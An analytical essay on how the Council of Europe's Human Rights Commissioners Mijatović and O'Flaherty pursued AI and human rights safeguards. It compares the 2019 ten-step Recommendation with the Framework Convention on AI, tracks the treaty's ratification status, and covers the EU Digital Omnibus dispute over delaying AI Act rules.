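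Spain was setting up a dedicated AI supervisory agency, which it expected to open in late 2023. France and Finland had created ethics committees, and other governments tended to look to data protection authorities for oversight. National human rights structures had done more to prepare. Their European network set up a working group on AI in October 2022 and, like Equinet, the network of equality bodies, was an observer in the treaty negotiations.

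### Did the Netherlands make impact assessments mandatory?

Mijatović's most impressive claim in the 2023 Follow-up is that in 2022 the Netherlands became the first member state to require public institutions to carry out HRIAs before using algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. She wrote that the institutions also had to publish the results. This would have put the core of step 1 into law.

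Her links don't support that. They lead to an ECNL news item, a motion in the Dutch House of Representatives, and an impact assessment tool published by the government. The House uses motions to tell ministers what it wants them to do. A motion does not oblige a city or a tax office to do anything until the government or parliament turns it into a binding rule. Mijatović also described a "legal framework" with indicators for spotting infringements and options for reducing the risks, which sounds like the government's tool. She seems to have combined the motion and the tool and treated them as a law.

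Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most types of high-risk system. The duty applies in the Netherlands, but it is narrower than step 1 of the recommendation.

### Remedies and the court cases

Courts and regulators gave Mijatović her best evidence that existing law could deal with AI. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that the rules on police use of live facial recognition left too much to individual officers' discretion, and that the police had not properly assessed the effects on data protection and equality. A year later, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that the public could request the algorithm that assigned cases to judges. Courts in Amsterdam and London sided with ride-hailing drivers who had lost their work through automated decisions. The Dutch data protection authority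 fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for using a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a fraud blacklist.

The summaries contain some mistakes. Mijatović dated the drivers' cases to 2022, but linked to an April 2021 Guardian article about reinstated drivers. In describing the judgment on SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, she said that mistaken demands for large repayments ruined families, but that happened in the separate childcare benefits scandal. Neither error changes the main point, but the judgments are a safer source for citing these cases.

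The cases Mijatović cited also took several years to reach a first decision, and she thought their small number meant that many harms went unreported. Someone who doesn't know that an algorithm scored them is unlikely to sue over it. She asked states to consider collective redress, which would let many people affected by the same system bring one case. Collective redress suits these cases because a faulty model usually makes the same mistake about thousands of people, and each person's loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

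She also wanted courts, regulators and national human rights structures to have the power to suspend a system's use, delete datasets, and destroy systems built through unlawful data processing. Deletion matters because a company that is only fined can keep the model it trained on unlawfully processed data.

Mijatović's digital work after 2019 also covered spyware, software that secretly gives an attacker access to someone's phone or computer. She published an article called *Highly intrusive spyware threatens the essence of human rights*, and in the Follow-up she cited governments' continued use of such tools as an example of their slow response to AI. It is not a very good example, because spyware need not involve AI, but it raises the same problem of a state buying a powerful product from a private company and keeping the details secret.

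### Did the 2019 text cause any of this?

The review can't be used to determine whether states followed the Recommendation. Mijatović had no baseline for how many states assessed, registered or supervised AI systems in May 2019, and no comparison group that had not received her advice. She quoted no minister or law crediting the Recommendation. She described even the supposed Dutch law only as "aligned" with her text.

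Other causes are also plausible. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, which gave Spain a reason to set up a supervisor regardless of the Recommendation. Dutch politicians had just been through the childcare benefits scandal. One case in the Follow-up, a Finnish complaint about a bank's automated lending decisions, dates from 2017, two years before the Recommendation.

The clearest effects are on the bodies Mijatović worked with directly. She discussed algorithmic discrimination with the equality bodies in September 2019, and Equinet published a long report on AI and equality in 2020. The timing is consistent with her having influenced the report, but Equinet may already have been planning it. She could have asked all 46 governments what had influenced them, though a regular survey would have come close to the general reporting system that Resolution (99) 50 rules out.

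## What did the Commissioners want from binding AI rules, and what did they get?

Unlike a treaty, the 2019 Recommendation could not bind governments. Days after Mijatović published it, the member states' foreign ministers met in Helsinki, and on 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). According to Ó Fathaigh's *Ad Hoc Committee issues Recommendation on AI and human rights*, CAHAI was to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

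In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI found that human rights law already applied to AI but did not explicitly guarantee human control, technical robustness or transparency. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had passed laws on specific AI systems, for instance on testing self-driving cars. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case about an AI system. CAHAI proposed a mix of binding and non-binding instruments, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy reported.

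A second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 and negotiated the treaty. All 46 member states took part, as did the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty*. CAI finished its draft in March 2024, the Committee of Ministers adopted it in May, and states began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September. It is a framework convention, so it sets general principles and leaves each party to work out much of the detail.

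### Did the 2019 Recommendation shape the treaty?

There is little direct evidence that the Recommendation influenced CAHAI's work. In the Council of Europe study's chapters on definitions, risks and earlier work, CAHAI mentioned the Recommendation three times: in a footnote on definitions of AI, in a footnote listing related documents, and in a two-sentence paragraph naming the ten areas. None of these passages discusses an individual step. CAHAI was more positive about a 2020 Parliamentary Assembly report that proposed a binding instrument, calling the report "of significant relevance".

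CAHAI also said that it drew its principles for the treaty from Ienca and Vayena's survey of ethics guidelines and from its own discussions. The survey had excluded Mijatović's Recommendation, so the Recommendation could have affected the principles only through the discussions.

She also presented her principles to justice ministers in October 2019, a month after the Committee of Ministers created CAHAI, and later wrote that she had "closely followed" CAI's negotiations. But neither fact shows that the negotiators changed a provision because of her.

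The treaty and Mijatović's recommendation would probably look alike even if no negotiator had read the recommendation, because they share sources. Under Step 9 of the recommendation, authorities should consider a person's views before an automated decision takes effect, and the modernised Convention 108 already contained a similar right. The treaty's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's, and Mijatović's also resembled it.

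### The ten steps beside the treaty

All ten steps have some counterpart in the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), but six are weaker there. A step counts as "matched" if the treaty contains its main duty, even if it leaves out details.

| Step | Treaty articles | Result | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Impact assessment | 16 | Weakened | States must have measures for assessing risks, but need not require outside review or publication |
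| 2. Public consultation | 16, 19 | Weakened | Covers "important questions" about AI, not each purchase |
| 3. Private sector | 3 | Weakened | Each state chooses how to deal with companies |
| 4. Transparency | 8, 14, 15 | Weakened | Authorities inform affected people "where appropriate" |
| 5. Independent oversight | 26 | Matched | No list of specific powers |
| 6. Non-discrimination | 10, 17 | Matched | No audits of predictive policing |
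| 7. Data protection | 11 | Matched | Relies mostly on existing law |
| 8. Expression, assembly, work | 4, 5 | Weakened | Nothing specific on jobs or facial recognition |
| 9. Remedies | 9, 14, 15 | Weakened | No express right to human review |
| 10. AI literacy | 20 | Matched | Covers digital skills generally |

The treaty contains none of Mijatović's strictest rules. It does not require an authority to suspend a risky system until the authority has fixed the problem, or to reject a vendor that uses trade secrets to avoid scrutiny. It does not ban systems too complex for human review or include a rule on the burden of proof. The city that wanted a fraud-scoring model could comply with national rules based on the treaty without ever publishing its assessment.

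Some of the weakening is sensible. Step 1 of the recommendation doesn't exempt systems that pose no risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it covers even a town hall's spam filter. CAHAI wanted states to exempt such systems, and the treaty requires them to match their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

The treaty also requires each party to report on its implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that, whereas Mijatović's mandate ruled out a general reporting system for states. Once the treaty is in force, a party that ignores even a vague article breaks international law, so the treaty may be more useful than a precise recommendation that governments can ignore without legal consequences.

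### What Mijatović asked for at the end

Late in the negotiations, Mijatović set out in a statement what she thought the treaty still needed, but she got little of it. The Council of Europe published the statement between her May 2023 Follow-up and the end of the talks in March 2024.

She first asked that states be required to create a legal framework that protects people from all human rights violations, whether by public bodies or companies. Article 3 meets the public part of this request by requiring parties to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, parties must "address risks and impacts", but each party decides whether to do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice and can change it later.

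She also wanted any exemption to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate, but the treaty does not contain that test. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The exemption matters less for European intelligence services than it seems to, because the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to them. The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to that convention or subject to its Court.

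The treaty does not cover national defence at all. Mijatović could hardly have won an argument for including it, because the Council of Europe's Statute has excluded defence from the organisation's work since 1949.

Her clearest defeat was on banning unacceptable uses of AI, for which she had wanted criteria that would apply to all parties. In 2020, CAHAI had named possible candidates for a ban: social scoring, covert manipulation of individuals, and remote biometric recognition that risks mass surveillance. Article 16 names none of these and instead requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore comply without banning live facial recognition if it considers the practice compatible with all three.

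She did better on remedies. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies, enough information for people to contest a decision, and a way to complain to an authority. But a state must provide remedies only to the extent that its international obligations require them, and in a way consistent with its domestic legal system. For a state that already accepts the right to an effective remedy under the European Convention, the main additions are the duties on information and complaints.

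Her last demand, human review of automated decisions, is not in the treaty's articles. Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees" when an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, and the explanatory report gives review by a human as an example. A claimant could cite the report as a guide to interpreting the treaty, but a government could reply that it had chosen a different guarantee.

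### Why the negotiators left so much to governments

Civil society groups made many of the same complaints. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, who had taken part in the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that the negotiators had watered the treaty down into broad principles with so many caveats that it would be hard to enforce. She called the lighter treatment of companies and the national security exemption a "double standard".

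The negotiators' main reason was that they wanted countries outside Europe to join. Euractiv reported in early 2024 that the United States was pushing to limit the treaty to public bodies and that the European Commission was resisting. The United States had no general AI statute and little prospect of passing one, so it probably would not have joined a treaty that imposed detailed duties on every company. The choice in Article 3 kept both sides in the treaty. There is also a good argument for including the United States, because many of the companies whose systems Europeans use are based there.

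Whether this was a good trade depends on ratification. Five countries outside the Council of Europe have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), but none has ratified. Meanwhile, the weaker wording applies to everyone, including European states that might have accepted something stronger.

The parties' declarations show how differently they can treat companies under the treaty. Norway declared it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The EU said it would apply the principles and obligations through its own AI Act.

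### Where the treaty stands

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is not in force. On 23 October 2026, its entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June.

According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by its member states. Once it has them, three months must pass before it takes effect on the first day of the following month. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not apply until April 2027.

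The EU signed for its 27 countries, so the missing three will almost certainly have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. Opposition in the European Parliament did not hold up the EU. Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

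### O'Flaherty's agenda

Michael O'Flaherty succeeded Mijatović in April 2024, after CAI had finished the draft treaty. In November he told Euronews that the EU's AI Act was an "important precedent" but that it was "way too early" to judge it (Walsh, 2024, *'AI could transform our world but has enormous risks'*). He described the treaty as a different kind of instrument that commits states to making human rights central to AI oversight.

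His priorities reflect how much AI had changed since 2019. In May 2025 he consulted experts on AI and human rights, and in October he published his conclusions. The Council of Europe's *3rd Periodic Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists the main worries:

- Companies can profile people in depth by combining data about them.
- AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may be dangerous in security work.
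- Companion chatbots could make people more isolated.
- Large language models spread "careless speech", meaning subtly inaccurate information.

Mijatović had concentrated on systems that score and sort people. O'Flaherty still thought the existing rules were robust and that the immediate problem was getting states to implement them.

O'Flaherty was more critical two months later. His *Keynote address* (2025), given to a parliamentary conference in London on 15 December, listed seven requirements for effective oversight: the right scope, attention to every kind of human rights risk, testing throughout a system's life, strong regulators, remedies, human control and transparency. Most of these are in the ten steps. On scope, he said that Europe had more or less achieved a wide definition of AI, but was "not so good" at covering companies as well as public bodies and "bad" at covering security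 and military uses. Mijatović had failed to close these last two gaps. He still urged states to ratify the treaty, because it "comes to nothing" until they do.

States and companies had told O'Flaherty that they found it hard to test whether an AI system respects human rights, so he recommended HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He also proposed giving national human rights institutions a formal role in AI oversight to help regulators that lack expertise. He said that only Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark had done this.

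He was too confident about transparency. He dismissed the industry's claim that its systems are black boxes and said regulators can get enough access to the algorithms to control them. Full access would let regulators run tests that outsiders can't, but it would not let them reliably explain a large language model's individual decisions.

On 6 and 7 November 2025 O'Flaherty had also met civil society organisations in Paris to discuss generative AI. The result was *Governing generative AI: closing the gaps to protect human rights*, which the Council of Europe announced on 17 March 2026. It recommends that states:

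- give civil society a meaningful, funded part in decisions about AI;
- open the data that AI systems use to independent researchers, journalists and NGOs, and make public procurement more transparent;
- fund national human rights structures and regulators well enough to enforce EU digital law;
- invest more in digital literacy and human rights compliance.

The report also calls for companies to ask before using people's data, instead of assuming consent, and for bans on uses that carry a serious risk of human rights violations. The bans are close to what Mijatović had wanted from the treaty. The recommendation on funding civil society responds to one of the participants' main complaints, the imbalance with industry lobbying. They had an obvious interest in it, which doesn't make it wrong, but a consultation that included companies or finance ministries might have produced a different list.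 The report is a chair's summary of a meeting and gives officials less detail than the 2019 Recommendation and its checklist.

### The dispute over simplifying EU rules

O'Flaherty's most urgent warning was about deregulation. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act and other EU digital laws. A week later he discussed it with Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei, who lead the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act. In the March report O'Flaherty wrote that "simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards" and that a badly handled reform would signal to people that their rights mattered less than deregulation.

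The Commission had a reasonable case for at least some delay. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Without them, small companies and any consultants they paid would have had to guess what the law required. The Commission estimated that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

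Critics thought the package went much further than fixing a timetable. EDRi called it a "massive reopening" of the EU's core digital protections, RTÉ reported. In one of the harder disputes, the Commission wanted to let more companies process sensitive data, such as health and ethnicity, to check their systems for bias. An auditor can't measure discrimination against disabled people without knowing who is disabled, but the same data could do a lot of harm if a company leaked or misused it.

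O'Flaherty also rejected the economic argument. In London he said that China has the world's most regulated AI industry and one of its most creative. He cited the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, aversion to risk, restrictive immigration policies and the lack of a digital single market. China's example shows only that a heavily regulated industry can innovate. Much of China's regulation serves state control of information, and we don't know how its companies would have done with less of it. Bradford's argument is better, but even if other factors explain most of the lag, a particular rule can still do more harm than good. The AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply, so neither side could point to results.

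EU governments and the Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the rejection of some of the most dangerous changes but described the deal as a rollback of fundamental rights protections. The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* (2026) objected to the changes on sensitive data and discrimination.

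The delay also applies to Article 27 of the AI Act, so a public body that starts using a high-risk system in early 2027 will not yet have to carry out an impact assessment under that article.

Eight days after the deal, the EU ratified the Framework Convention, relying on the AI Act to meet the treaty's duties concerning private companies. If enough states ratify during the next year, the treaty could bind the EU before the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems apply. Other EU law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, would meet some of the treaty's requirements in the meantime.

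By then, O'Flaherty had widened his warning beyond AI. Presenting his annual report to the Parliamentary Assembly on 22 April 2026, he spoke of a "profound change of era" that threatened the foundations of human rights and named AI as one of several causes, according to Agence Europe's *Very foundations of fundamental rights are now under threat*. In early October, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI's effect on jobs, a subject the treaty barely touches. The resolution calls for a transition that protects workers, according to the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page. Step 8 of Mijatović's recommendation had already asked states to prepare for AI's effect on jobs, but neither the recommendation nor the resolution is binding.
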